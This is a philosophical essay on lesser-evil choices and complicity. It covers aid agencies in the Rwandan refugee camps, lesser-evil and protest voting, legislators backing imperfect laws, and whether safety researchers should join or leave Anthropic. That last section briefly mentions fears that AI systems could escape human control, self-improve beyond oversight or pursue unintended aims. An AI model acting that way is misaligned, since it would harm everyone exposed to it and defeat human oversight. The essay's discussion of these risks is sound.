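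In July cholera broke out among the refugees in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and agencies rushed to contain it. Once they had, it was clear that the leaders were using the camps as bases for reconquering Rwanda. Militias regularly threatened or killed refugees who wanted to go home, according to an interview in The Security Distillery's *Doctors with dilemmas*. In November the agencies working in Zaire asked the UN Security Council for an international police force to separate the killers from the other refugees, but none came.

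MSF's French section had criticised the arrangement as early as June, when it called Benaco a "humanitarian façade" at a press conference, according to an MSF chronology (2019). It left Zaire in November and Tanzania in December. The section argued publicly that a humanitarian organisation has only the mandate it gives itself, so nothing obliged it to stay, and that its aid was strengthening the people who had carried out the genocide and making them look legitimate. The medical emergency was also over. According to The Moscow Times' *Charity Quits Camps*, Fiona Terry, who coordinated the section's work in Tanzania, said that between 2% and 4% of the refugees were malnourished, compared with about 7% of local Tanzanians.

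The Belgian, Dutch and Spanish sections stayed. They argued that the refugees still needed help and that nobody had yet tried everything that might loosen the leaders' grip. In a July message, the Dutch section had told its teams to carry on working while publicly pressing for the perpetrators to face justice (MSF, 2025). The Dutch now collected evidence for lobbying governments, and the Belgians began what they called "humanitarian resistance", an effort to weaken the leaders' hold on the aid. Conditions did not improve. In July 1995 both sections decided to leave, and by December they had ended their programmes.

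This outcome supports the French prediction that aid workers could not reform the camps from inside. It doesn't prove that the other sections were wrong to try, because in November 1994 nobody could be sure of the outcome, and refugees received care for another year. Because those sections stayed, the French departure did less harm to patients, who could still find a doctor, but it probably also did little to weaken the militias.

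The French section's stated reasons were mainly about the leaders' power over the refugees, not MSF's good name, so the charge of self-indulgence doesn't fit them. Lepora and Goodin don't think that agencies should necessarily have refused to be complicit for the sake of their integrity. They take the principal wrong to be the militias' use of civilians as human shields, and they grade how serious each contribution to it was. The gravest was setting up camps without separating fighters from civilians, because leaders excluded from the camps could not have exploited the aid as they did. UNHCR made matters worse by letting camp leaders choose the 300 people it hired to police the camps. Supplying food and water was only potentially essential to the militias' plans. It mattered only if the militias diverted the supplies and, in some possible course of events, would have failed without them.

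Lepora and Goodin conclude that the agencies were right to help at the height of the cholera epidemic, but that in other circumstances they should refuse if their complicity would do more harm than their aid would do good. The same act could therefore be justified in July and doubtful by December. In July, treating cholera saved people who would otherwise have died within days. By December, the leaders were still taking their share, but the refugees in Tanzania were better fed than their neighbours.

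### Dirty hands or spattered hands

The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein argues that the agencies that stayed had "spattered hands" rather than the "dirty hands" people often attribute to them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her view, other people's actions soiled the agencies' hands, and the agencies did not intentionally do harm to achieve some greater good.

The difference is clear if one imagines each case without the harm. Walzer's politician can't carry out his plan without the torture, whereas the agencies' plan would have worked better if the militias had stolen nothing. Rubenstein also worries that talk of complicity makes aid workers' intentions sound worse than they are and pushes agencies to leave when they should stay. Keskin (2016) explains in *Rubenstein’s Analysis of the Humanitarian INGOs* that Rubenstein wants agencies to work out which moral compromises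 they should grudgingly accept, and doesn't expect them to avoid every one.

Her term suits a nurse who vaccinates children in a camp that killers control, but it is less suitable for the decision to let those killers compile the food lists. The agencies did not want anyone to steal food, but they chose to give suspected murderers power over the people those suspects were threatening. The refugees could fairly complain that this in itself wronged them. If nothing else would have got food to them in time, the decision may have been justified, which would make it close to a real case of dirty hands.

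"Spattered" can also suggest an accident, which fits only the beginning. In May most of the staff at Benaco did not know whom they were dealing with. By November they did, and an agency that stayed was accepting damage it could foresee. Staying could still have been right, but the agency then owed the refugees a serious effort to take control of the aid from the leaders, as the Belgian section tried to do.

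## Voting for a candidate or a law one only partly supports

A voter contributes far less to what a government does than an aid agency contributes to running a refugee camp. But many voters share the aid workers' worry that choosing the better of two bad options means supporting something wrong.

### Whether a vote endorses the candidate

Suppose the engineer is voting in a national election and thinks candidate A is bad and candidate B is much worse. If voting for A means approving of A, she can't honestly do it. A contributor to Public Discourse, an American online journal, recalls that some prominent opponents of abortion once called it immoral to vote for George W. Bush because he accepted exceptions to a ban. They assumed that a vote endorses everything a candidate says and does. The contributor replies that it would then always be wrong to vote for anyone who promotes anything immoral.

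Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky gave a better reason to connect voting with approval in *Democracy and Decision* (1993). A shopper gets what she picks, but a single vote almost never decides a large election. They argue that voting is therefore more like cheering at a football match, where people show support without expecting to change the score. This is mainly a theory of why people vote as they do, but someone might conclude from it that if a vote is only an expression, the engineer should express what she believes by voting for C, a minor candidate she really likes.

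A vote for candidate A can express opposition to candidate B, and many voters say that theirs does. In November 2024, Pew Research Center (2024) asked 8,072 people who had voted in the US presidential election whether their vote was more for their own candidate or against the other one. It had asked the same question in 2020.

| Share of all voters | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| For Trump | 36% | 40% |
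| Against his opponent (Biden, then Harris) | 11% | 9% |
| For his opponent | 24% | 23% |
| Against Trump | 28% | 24% |
| **Total voting mainly against someone** | **39%** | **33%** |

About half of Harris's voters in 2024 were mainly voting against Trump. Another large survey that year, AP VoteCast, found only about a third, as Newsday reported, so these numbers are rough. The newest survey, described in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), used a different question and covered about 80,000 voters in the November 2026 midterm elections. About four in ten said they meant their vote for Congress to oppose President Trump, according to EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026), and just under two in ten meant to support him. Trump was not on the ballot, so this doesn't show how many people voted mainly against the rival candidate.

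Pew's figures also bear on Arendt's warning that people who choose the lesser evil soon forget that they chose evil. About a month before the 2024 election, 15% of registered voters preferred Trump mainly because they opposed Harris. After he won, 9% of voters gave that reason. In 2020, the share backing Biden mainly to oppose Trump fell from 33% to 28% after Biden won. The share voting mainly against the winner hardly changed in either year. The drops may partly come from comparing registered voters with people who actually voted, but they are also what one would expect if some people came to approve of a candidate they had at first only preferred to the other.

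### The case for voting for the lesser evil

Halle and Chomsky (2016), in *An Eight Point Brief for LEV (Lesser Evil Voting)*, addressed left-wing Americans who disliked both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. They advised voting for Clinton in "swing" states, which either candidate could win. In safe states, people could vote for a third party or stay at home. The political theorist Julia Maskivker, writing in Good Authority during the same campaign, argued that voting for the lesser evil is a duty. Together their arguments run like this:

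1. People should judge a vote by its likely consequences for others, not by how well it expresses their own values.
2. In a swing state, the only consequence of a vote is to make A or B slightly more likely to win.
3. B would probably cause much more suffering than A.
4. People have a duty to help others when helping costs them little.
5. Casting an informed vote costs little.

So a voter in a swing state ought to vote for A.

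The first three premises come from Halle and Chomsky and the last two from Maskivker. She compares the voter to a driver on a deserted road who sees a pedestrian having an epileptic seizure. The driver must stop and call for help even if that makes him late for work, but not if he thinks he is having a heart attack himself. On this view, as in Frowe's argument about the trolley, choosing the less harmful option is a rescue and is therefore required.

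Halle and Chomsky also warn that if the left helps Trump to win, people will accuse it, with some justice, of not caring about his victims, and possible supporters will stay with the political establishment. This warning is hard to reconcile with premise 2. If the way people vote can damage a movement's reputation, votes do more than change who wins, and they might also change what parties offer.

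Because the third premise is a factual claim, Halle and Chomsky call their advice provisional. They think Trump's policies on climate, immigration and policing make him clearly worse than Clinton. But they accept that the same reasoning would support a vote for Trump if his foreign policy turned out to be safer than Clinton's by enough to outweigh the rest.

### What a single vote is worth

A tiny chance of a very large benefit can be worth a lot. This is the reply to the objection to premise 4 that a voter will almost certainly change nothing, unlike the driver, who will almost certainly help the pedestrian. Suppose the engineer has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, about what Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated for voters in the closest states in 2008. Suppose also that A's victory would be worth $1,000 more than B's, on average, to each of 300 million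 people. The total at stake is $300 billion, so her vote for A has an expected value of $30,000.

Almost all of the $30,000 expected benefit goes to other people. The voter's own expected gain is a hundredth of a cent, so she has practically no self-interested reason to vote. But if she cares about others, $30,000 is a large return on an hour or two of her time.

Her vote is worth much less in a safe seat, only $30 if her chance of deciding the result is 1 in 10 billion. Its value also depends on whether she is right about which candidate is better. If *r* is the probability that she is right, and a wrong choice would do as much harm as a right one would do good, the expected value of her vote in the swing state is $30,000 × (2*r* − 1).

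| Chance that she is right | Expected value of her vote |
|---|---|
| 100% | $30,000 |
| 90% | $24,000 |
| 75% | $15,000 |
| 60% | $6,000 |
| 50% | $0 |
| 40% | −$6,000 |

Feeling certain is poor evidence that *r* is high, since millions of people on the other side feel just as certain. A high match score is also weak evidence, because it compares her opinions with what the candidates promise, not with what their policies would do. Time spent learning more may therefore be worth more than time spent voting.

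A's lead over B falls by one vote if the engineer switches from A to C, and by two if she switches from A to B, so the slogan that a vote for C is "really a vote for B" is inaccurate. In the swing state, voting for C instead of A gives up an expected $30,000, a serious loss but only about half of what she would give up by voting for B.

Some defenders of lesser-evil voting don't want the duty to depend on these odds. Maskivker argues that we condemn careless voting even though one careless vote changes nothing, so we should also condemn failing to vote well. But people can avoid voting carelessly by staying home, so this comparison doesn't establish a duty to vote. The *Public Discourse* contributor gives a better argument. Everyone is better off if everyone cooperates in choosing a decent government, and a person who leaves this to others makes an exception for herself. He concludes that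 people should vote "as if" the outcome depended on them.

Taken literally, that rule would require the engineer to vote for A even in the safest seat in the country, where Halle and Chomsky would let her vote for C. He does allow a vote for someone who can't win if it has better long-term consequences. Everyone who prefers C could safely follow Halle and Chomsky's advice only if there aren't too many of them. Suppose A is expected to beat B by 60,000 votes to 40,000. If 15,000 of A's voters prefer C and all of them switch, A still wins by 5,000. If 25,000 switch, A loses to B by 5,000.

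### Votes meant to change a party

*A Limited Defense of Spoiler Voting* challenges premise 2. A "spoiler" is a minor candidate who takes enough votes from one major candidate to let the other win. The paper builds on the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's account of mandates, which holds that the more support an official has among the people, the more reason she has to follow her own judgement rather than defer to what the public wants. Every vote changes the winner's mandate by a small but certain amount, even if it has no chance of changing who wins.

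Votes also carry information. According to *A Limited Defense of Spoiler Voting*, a reluctant vote for A strengthens A's mandate and wrongly suggests the voter likes A's harmful policies. Staying home weakens the mandate, but politicians can't tell a principled abstainer from someone who doesn't care. A vote for C weakens the mandate and indicates which policies the voter prefers. So if the engineer is sure she won't decide the election, and C's policies are good enough on the whole, she should vote for C.

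To compare this with the value of helping A, suppose that a million votes for C would push the winner into adopting a policy worth $10 to each of 300 million people. The total benefit would be $3 billion, or an average of $3,000 per vote. In the safe seat, a vote for C would then be worth far more than a vote for A, which is worth $30. Even if the votes had only a 1 in 50 chance of changing the policy, a vote for C would be worth $60. In the swing state, a vote for A would be worth more, at $30,000.

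A HuffPost contributor argues that protest votes have no effect in a two-party system, where small parties don't join coalition governments. He recommends demonstrations, letters and early work to get better candidates onto the ballot. *A Limited Defense* accepts that these methods can help, but points out that newspapers can ignore a march, whereas officials must count every vote for a registered candidate. Surveys like Pew's weaken the claim about misinformation, because they show politicians that many of their voters were only opposing someone else. According to the paper itself, protest votes have a mixed record of success.

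Its second argument, which applies to groups large enough to make A lose the election, relies on the Norms Game, a computer simulation by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Each of 20 players has chances to cheat. A player who cheats gains 3 points, and every other player loses 1. Anyone who catches a cheat can punish him, in which case the cheat loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. Successful players leave more copies of themselves in the next round. Cheating fell at first. Then punishing died out, because punishers lost points and got nothing directly in return, and cheating came back. When players could also punish those who had failed to punish, cheating stayed rare.

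The paper infers that voters who never punish a party for breaking its promises should expect it to break more of them. As in the housing official's repeated choice, a loss now may prevent larger ones later. But the game doesn't account for who is harmed. Axelrod's punishers bear the losses from punishing, whereas B's victory would hurt many people who never agreed to it, and the *HuffPost* contributor objects that the harm usually falls on those who are already worst off. A might also respond to losing by moving towards B, because winning a voter from B improves A's margin over B by two, while winning one back from C improves it by only one.

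Another contributor to Public Discourse defends lesser-evil voting with the example of the US election of 1860, which is a good test of both sides. Abraham Lincoln opposed the spread of slavery but accepted it in the states where it already existed, and the three other main candidates either defended slavery or wanted to avoid the question. A voter who refused to support anyone who tolerated slavery would have withheld a vote from the candidate most likely to contain it. The argument is convincing about 1860, but Lincoln's Republican Party was only six years old, and it existed because many voters had been willing to leave older parties.

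### India's "none of the above" button

Researchers can seldom tell whether a vote for a minor party is a protest or real support. Protest is easier to identify in India, where voters can choose "None Of The Above" (NOTA). Electronic voting machines had made it impossible to hand in a blank ballot, so in 2013 the Supreme Court ordered this option for all state and national elections. Officials count and publish NOTA votes, but the candidate with the most votes wins even if NOTA gets a majority.

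Indian states hold their elections in different years, so Ujhelyi, Chatterjee and Szabó (2020), in *None Of The Above*, could compare changes in turnout between states that already had the "none of the above" (NOTA) button and states that didn't have it yet. In the average district, the button raised turnout by 2 to 3 percentage points. Using a model adapted from economists' studies of how shoppers switch between products, they estimated that about two thirds of NOTA voters would have stayed at home without the button. The rest would have spread their votes among many candidates, so protest voting changed the winner in less than 0.5% of the elections.

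Because ballots are secret, these estimates come from district totals and depend on the model's assumptions. They suggest that a harmless way of rejecting every candidate takes few votes from the lesser evil. They also partly support Brennan and Lomasky, since people went to the polls to press a button that couldn't affect who won. But only about 1.5% of voters chose it, and Ujhelyi and colleagues leave open whether those voters enjoyed expressing themselves or hoped to send politicians a message. The estimates don't show that voting for a spoiler is equally harmless, because a well-known spoiler can draw most of its votes from one side.

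### Refusing on grounds of conscience

Some voters would refuse to vote for A even if they knew a protest would achieve nothing. The Conversation's *Is the ‘lesser of two evils’ an ethical choice for voters?* compares a third-party vote to conscientious objection and draws on Bernard Williams's account of integrity. Refusing is easiest to defend when the act would violate a person's central commitment and refusing would do little harm to others. A committed vegan may turn down meat at a friend's dinner, but should probably eat it if she is a peace envoy and her host is easily offended and controls nuclear weapons.

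The article concludes that most voters who dislike A can't claim that their integrity is at stake, because few people have built their lives around voting only for the best candidate. This is probably true of most people, but a lifelong pacifist, for example, might find voting for either of two supporters of a war a betrayal of what she has lived for. If she lives in a safe seat, her refusal costs other people about $30 in expected benefits, and it would be unreasonable to press her to vote. In the swing state it costs them $30,000, and she has to take that seriously.

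The first *Public Discourse* contributor is stricter. He accepts that one must refuse to do anything immoral, but thinks it is often self-indulgent to refuse a permissible act that would prevent a great evil. This assumes that voting for A is permissible, which the pacifist denies. He defends the assumption by treating a vote as remote material cooperation, which is permissible if the voter has a proportionate reason and doesn't vote for A because of A's wrongful policies. To answer him, the pacifist would have to say which constraint her vote would break, which someone who merely finds A distasteful could not do.

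### Whether voters share in their leaders' wrongs

Suppose the engineer votes for A, and A's government later tortures a prisoner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several arguments that citizens in a democracy share the guilt. Martin Hollis held that a government's authority comes from the people, and wrote of political leaders, "When their hands get dirty, so do ours." Dennis Thompson thought such leaders act with the citizens' consent and on the citizens' principles. David Archard appeals to a moral division of labour, arguing that citizens authorise politicians to take on a role with its own moral permissions, so the citizens share in what the role requires.

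Coady replies that authorising someone to do a job doesn't authorise every means of doing it. A person who hires a debt collector hasn't agreed to have the debtor tortured, even if nothing else would recover the money. The acts are also often illegal, or contrary to what the leader promised before the election. Citizens also disagree about the torture, and Coady says that those who think it was a wrong the leader had to commit share in it, while those who think it should never have happened don't share in it merely by being citizens.

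His reply is a good answer to the claim that all citizens share the guilt, since that claim would also blame people who voted for B or campaigned against torture. It is less convincing for someone who voted for A after A had promised to torture prisoners, because she knowingly helped, however slightly, to bring the torture about. If B would have tortured far more people and nobody else could win, her vote may be justified, but she can't say that she had no part in the torture. She also has more reason than most to write to her representative or support the prisoner's lawyers. If A had promised not to torture prisoners, she was deceived, and the responsibility is almost entirely A's.

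### Legislators and imperfect laws

A legislator's vote is much more likely to be decisive than a citizen's, and it is usually public. She also votes on a particular text, so she can't say, as a citizen can, that she chose a candidate despite one of his policies. In section 73 of the 1995 encyclical *Evangelium Vitae*, Pope John Paul II wrote that it is never permissible to vote for an intrinsically unjust law, and he counted laws permitting abortion among them. He then considered a legislator whose vote would decide whether a more restrictive abortion law replaced a more permissive one. He concluded that she may support proposals that limit the harm if the permissive law can't be eliminated entirely and her absolute opposition to abortion is well known.

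Catholic philosophers disagree about what this allows. John Finnis argues that the vote should be judged by the change the legislator chooses to make. If the law permits abortion up to 24 weeks and she votes for a limit of 16, she is choosing to prohibit abortions between those dates. Earlier abortions were already legal, and she accepts that only because she can't yet change it. If the country had banned abortion, the same bill would make some abortions legal, and she would have to oppose it. Colin Harte replies that a law that still permits some abortions is unjust whatever it replaces, so voting for it is wrong in itself. On his reading, section 73 covers only limiting measures that are just in themselves.

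The disagreement doesn't depend on one's view of abortion. A legislator might think it unjust to hold any suspect without a lawyer, and face a bill that would cut the time police may do so from ten days to two. On Finnis's reasoning, she would be voting to end eight days of injustice, while on Harte's she would be voting for a law that authorises the remaining two days.

Finnis has the stronger argument here. A suspect held for two days under the new law would have been held for at least as long under the old one, so her vote takes no protection away from anyone. The requirement that her opposition be well known also addresses the worry about endorsement, because she can meet it by saying publicly that two days is still too long and that she will vote for a complete ban when she can.

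Harte's objection is stronger when a bill sacrifices one group to help another. Suppose the bill cuts the limit to two days for adults but also lets the police hold children for two days, which the current law forbids. It might greatly reduce the total days people spend in custody without a lawyer. But the children would lose a protection they already had, so the legislator couldn't say she was merely leaving in place a wrong she couldn't abolish. She would need a lesser-evil justification for what the bill does to them, and she should first try to have that clause removed.

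## Joining or staying with an institution one agrees with more than its rivals

A legislator can vote for a bill and attack it the next morning. Someone who takes a job gives an institution years of work, and usually has little say in how it uses them. People who defend such a step often start from the fact that the institution is closer to their values than its rivals are. For the engineer and utility A, the full argument for affiliation runs like this:

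1. A matches my values better than its rivals do.
2. A will go on acting with or without me.
3. My presence will improve what happens by more than it strengthens what is wrong.
4. Joining breaks no constraint.
5. I have no better use for my work.

So I should join A.

The first premise establishes very little by itself, because it compares A with B, while the engineer has to compare what happens if she works at A with what happens if she doesn't. If A will release 20 units a year and B 50 whatever she does, her choice of employer makes no difference to the river. If she could cut B's discharge by 15 units and A's by only 2, she would do more good at the utility she likes less. Agreement helps indirectly, since managers who share some of her aims are more likely to listen to her and less likely to ask her to do something she thinks wrong. But she could get better evidence about that by talking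 to people who already work there.

She might say instead, "If I work for any utility, it should be A." But that conditional obligation doesn't show that she may work for a utility, just as "if you murder someone, you should do it gently" doesn't show that you may murder.

### Whether someone else would do the job

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if one declined. Suppose the engineer would cause 20 units of harm in a post at A, and the next candidate would cause 30. If A is certain to fill the post, the engineer prevents 10 units of harm by accepting it. But A might not find anyone else, and since an empty post causes no harm, accepting it would then add 20 units.

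| Chance that the post stays empty | Expected harm if she declines | Harm if she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 18 | 20 |

If there is a 0.3 chance that the post stays empty, declining leads to an expected 0.7 × 30, or 21 units, so she should still accept if she cares only about the total. Declining is better at a 0.4 chance, and the two options are equal at one in three. So even when someone worse would probably take the job, that can fail to justify her taking it. The reply "someone worse would do it" is also weakest for people with rare skills, who may be able to do the most good in a post but whose refusal is the most likely to leave it empty.

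People often apply replaceability to the harm a job does but forget to apply it to the good. Suppose anyone in the post would cause 30 units of harm, and the engineer would do 12 units of good there while a replacement would do 10. She may tell herself that the harm would happen anyway and still take credit for all 12 units of good. If the replacement is certain to take the post when she declines, she adds only 2 units by accepting. Even a one in ten chance that the post would stay empty cancels that advantage, because declining then leads to an expected net harm of 0.9 × 20, or 18 units, the same as accepting.

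A group may also be hard to replace even when each member is easy to replace. Suppose A has 10 posts and only 12 people are qualified for them. Six are careful and would cause 20 units of harm each, and the other six are careless and would cause 30 each. A hires the careful ones first.

| Careful people who decline | Posts filled | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 240 |
| 1 | 10 | 250 |
| 2 | 10 | 260 |
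| 3 | 9 | 240 |
| 6 | 6 | 180 |

The first two people to refuse make things worse, but if all six refuse, the harm falls by a quarter. So one careful person can be right that her own refusal would do damage, even if someone who urges the entire profession to refuse is also right that this would help. A might respond by raising its pay or training new people, which would weaken the case for collective refusal. The table also assumes that every filled post does some harm. If a post exists to prevent harm, leaving it empty could be the worst result.

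### Leaving, speaking up and enlisting

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman gave the two main responses to an organisation that is going wrong their usual names, "exit" for leaving it and "voice" for trying to change it by complaining or organising. Managers have more reason to listen to people who might leave, so a credible threat of exit strengthens voice. But actual exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about the organisation's conduct may leave first. Suppose organisation A has to review any decision that at least 25 of its engineers oppose, and 30 oppose its plan to expand. If the six most worried engineers resign in protest, only 24 opponents are left and the plan goes ahead without a review, unless the resignations themselves alarm the managers.

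Hirschman also noticed that people can't fully leave an organisation whose conduct affects everyone. If the engineer resigns from A, she still has to live beside the river. Hirschman thought this could trap people, because the more dangerous an organisation becomes, the more reason they seem to have to stay and prevent the worst. Arendt's officials gave that reason for staying in their posts.

Victor Tadros applies the affiliation argument to an extreme case when he defends enlisting in an unjust war to restrain the army. Suppose a volunteer will have to kill two enemy soldiers who are rightly defending their country, but could stop his comrades from killing five civilians. Even if he is sure to succeed, he needs a lesser-evil justification for killing the soldiers. If that requires saving three lives for every person killed, he would have to save at least six people, so saving five would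 not justify the killings.

Coady objected that a volunteer's influence would probably be too small to make up for the killing. If this soldier has a one in five chance of restraining his unit, he can expect to save one civilian and will kill two soldiers. He may answer that another recruit would have killed the same two soldiers in his place. If so, his joining saves one life on balance, but someone who accepts a constraint against killing innocent people will say that he must not be the one to kill them.

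Coady's doubt about influence applies to almost any newcomer who plans to reform an institution, but his point about killing applies to far fewer. The engineer, for example, can work at A without killing anyone. To apply the argument to another job, one has to find out how much of the wrong a person must do to gain influence, and how much influence the job really brings.

### An AI company's argument for being at the frontier

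Researchers who worry about artificial intelligence have argued over these premises in public, mostly as they apply to Anthropic. The company makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others to build the most capable AI systems. Its founders left OpenAI to start it in 2021, and it has long presented itself as the more responsible company, as Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Many of these researchers think future systems could escape human control and even cause human extinction. They are especially worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones faster than people can follow.

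Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes Anthropic's founding premise as the belief that the world is better off if the people developing very advanced AI understand its risks and will make real sacrifices to avoid them. This premise and the claim that others will build such AI anyway form a serious argument for having safety-minded developers at the frontier, since less careful developers will lead if they hold back. A leading company can also study the most advanced models, show rivals that precautions are affordable and give governments credible evidence of danger.

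The argument assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make its rivals much more dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that without Anthropic its rivals would build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) with a 20% risk of catastrophe. If Anthropic competes, it has a one in three chance of building it first, with a 10% risk.

| Effect of Anthropic on its rivals | Rivals' risk | Total risk |
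|---|---|---|
| They copy its precautions | 15% | 13% |
| None | 20% | 17% |
| They hurry to keep up | 25% | 20% |
| They hurry much more | 30% | 23% |

In the third row, Anthropic is less than half as dangerous as its rivals, yet the total risk is the same as if it had never existed. In the fourth row, its existence raises the total risk. So a company can be better than all its competitors without making the world better off.

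Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until about August 2026, finds the company's net impact hard to justify. The letter argues that Anthropic has sped up the AI race by advancing the frontier itself, giving Chinese developers better models to learn from, and pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. Zarkesh also credits the company with valuable safety research, work on regulation and, more recently, sacrifices such as delaying its next large training run. These judgements are informed, but nobody has measured the effects well enough to show which row of the table is closest to the truth.

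### Why Carlsmith joined

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, where he studied the risks of advanced AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explained why he was moving to Anthropic to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave.

He put the probability that advanced AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and said there was a serious chance that Anthropic would play an important part in that. He thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that none should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. In his view, the benefits of advanced AI could not justify the risk, and the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence was that someone else might build it instead.

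Carlsmith felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have joining some of its competitors, because its attitudes to safety were closer to his. But he thought he was more worried than the typical employee about misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers didn't intend), and that he would probably have pushed harder for regulation than Anthropic had.

The most useful part of his argument is the distinction between whether the company is good for the world and whether his own work there would be, which people usually treat as one question. He thought Anthropic was probably good on balance, because he felt worse when he imagined the industry without it. He cautioned that this thought experiment also requires imagining what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. But he didn't think his decision depended on whether Anthropic was good on balance. He knew people whose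 safety work seemed good to him even though their institutions were much more likely than Anthropic to be doing harm.

An employee's effect can differ from the company's. If a company with 1,000 employees does 1,000 units of net harm, a new recruit with nothing else to go on should expect to add about 1 unit, because most jobs help a company do more of what it already does. Carlsmith accepts this estimate as a starting point. A researcher who adds that 1 unit but prevents 5 others still does good by working there. Someone at a company that does net good could also have a job that makes the company more dangerous.

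Whether Anthropic is good for the world is a separate question from whether a particular person should work there. Proving that the company does harm wouldn't prove that every safety researcher should resign, and a recruit can't rely on the company's good record but has to show what his own presence would change. Carlsmith raised a serious doubt about how much his own work would change. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey the document he was going to work on, in which case improving it would help little. He gave this argument some weight but thought the work worth trying.

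Carlsmith said less about moral constraints. If exposing everyone to a large risk of death without their consent violates their rights, the good a researcher does inside the company may not be enough to justify taking part. Carlsmith left the full argument aside and relied on a strong intuition that some safety researchers he knew were right to work at AI companies. A comparison with George, the chemist who was offered a job in weapons research, gives that intuition some support. George could do good in the job only by working slowly, whereas a safety researcher does good by doing the job well. The comparison gives less support to employees whose job is to make the models more capable.

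Carlsmith was also unsure whether Anthropic was the best place for his work. He didn't publish his comparison with other jobs, and he said that if he left, the most likely reason would be better work elsewhere. He accepted that Anthropic might already employ too many of the people who work on AI safety, which could make them think alike and leave too few for governments and charities. He thought his project fit better at Anthropic than anywhere else, and he accepted that working there would make this concentration worse.

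### What joining signals

Carlsmith worried that people would take his joining Anthropic as a stronger endorsement than he intended, and trust the company too much as a result. He published his disagreements partly to prevent this. He also admitted that joining expressed some approval, since he wouldn't have felt as comfortable at certain competitors.

His post was a good remedy for people who read it. But a company can mention in one line that a well-known critic of AI development has joined its staff, and few people who hear this will look up the critic's reservations.

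*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, accused the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and public support. It said Anthropic was racing to build the self-improving AI it warned about, had weakened its safety pledges, and was "not a safe AI company." More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories included Nobel laureates and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about the dangers of AI.

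The statement denies that Anthropic is safe, not that it is safer than OpenAI, so someone could sign it and still believe the first premise of the affiliation argument. Carlsmith himself had written that Anthropic lacked an adequate plan and was not immune to the pressures of the race. The statement is a better objection to careless endorsement. If people hear "the safest AI company" as "a safe AI company", every respected researcher who joins may add to a misunderstanding that helps the company grow.

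### The case for leaving

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked for four months after doing research at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that staff at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed that no rival would act as responsibly. Anthropic itself makes this argument, but Coxon thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

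According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon had not seen Anthropic sacrifice safety to stay ahead, but he expected that pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. Zarkesh, who had been at Anthropic much longer, describes something closer to the process Coxon feared. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on more capable models at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see advancing towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause its own progress under certain conditions regardless of what its rivals did.

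Each step may have been reasonable given the competition. The history still weakens the first premise for anyone who joined early, because the company changed substantially within a few years. Someone who had joined because Anthropic would not push the frontier would have needed a new reason to stay.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, and his reasons had more to do with the fifth premise. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes the dilemma of safety researchers who want to do right. If they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Benton thought governments were unlikely to slow AI development while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening inside, so he was moving to METR, an independent organisation that assesses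 the risks of AI systems.

Benton's choice doesn't imply that his former colleagues should follow him. An outside evaluator needs people inside the company who will give it access, explain the systems and take its findings seriously. If every safety researcher at Anthropic moved to METR, METR might learn less even with the extra staff.

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, made a much broader appeal in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He accepts that employees have "real reasons to continue", above all their access to information and resources, but argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough. He rejects the claims that America must reach self-improving AI before China and that one company must reach it before the others, because he thinks none of them is prepared to build it safely.

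That last point doesn't defeat the lesser-evil argument, since one unprepared company can still be less dangerous than another. Bengio's case is stronger as an appeal to a group. One researcher who leaves may just be replaced by a less careful one, as in the first rows of the table of 12 applicants. If many researchers with scarce skills left together, the companies might have to slow down. His appeal could also bring such a group together, because people are more willing to leave if they expect others to leave too.

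Bengio's appeal could equally make things worse. The people most likely to answer it are those who care most about safety, and they may be preventing more harm than they cause. If 50 safety researchers leave and 2,000 engineers who build the models stay, the companies may continue at the same speed with fewer precautions. So the appeal gives people who make the models more capable a stronger reason to leave than it gives safety researchers. The third premise is hard for them to defend anyway, because their daily work strengthens what they believe is dangerous.

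Bengio also offered LawZero as an alternative. He had founded this non-profit to build AI that is safe by design, and said that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He therefore has an interest in recruiting, but LawZero is also a counterexample to the claim that researchers could do nothing useful elsewhere. A researcher who leaves for LawZero gives up less than one who leaves for a job unrelated to AI.

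### Speaking up from inside

Some people who stay have also spoken in public. On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the means to slow down together.

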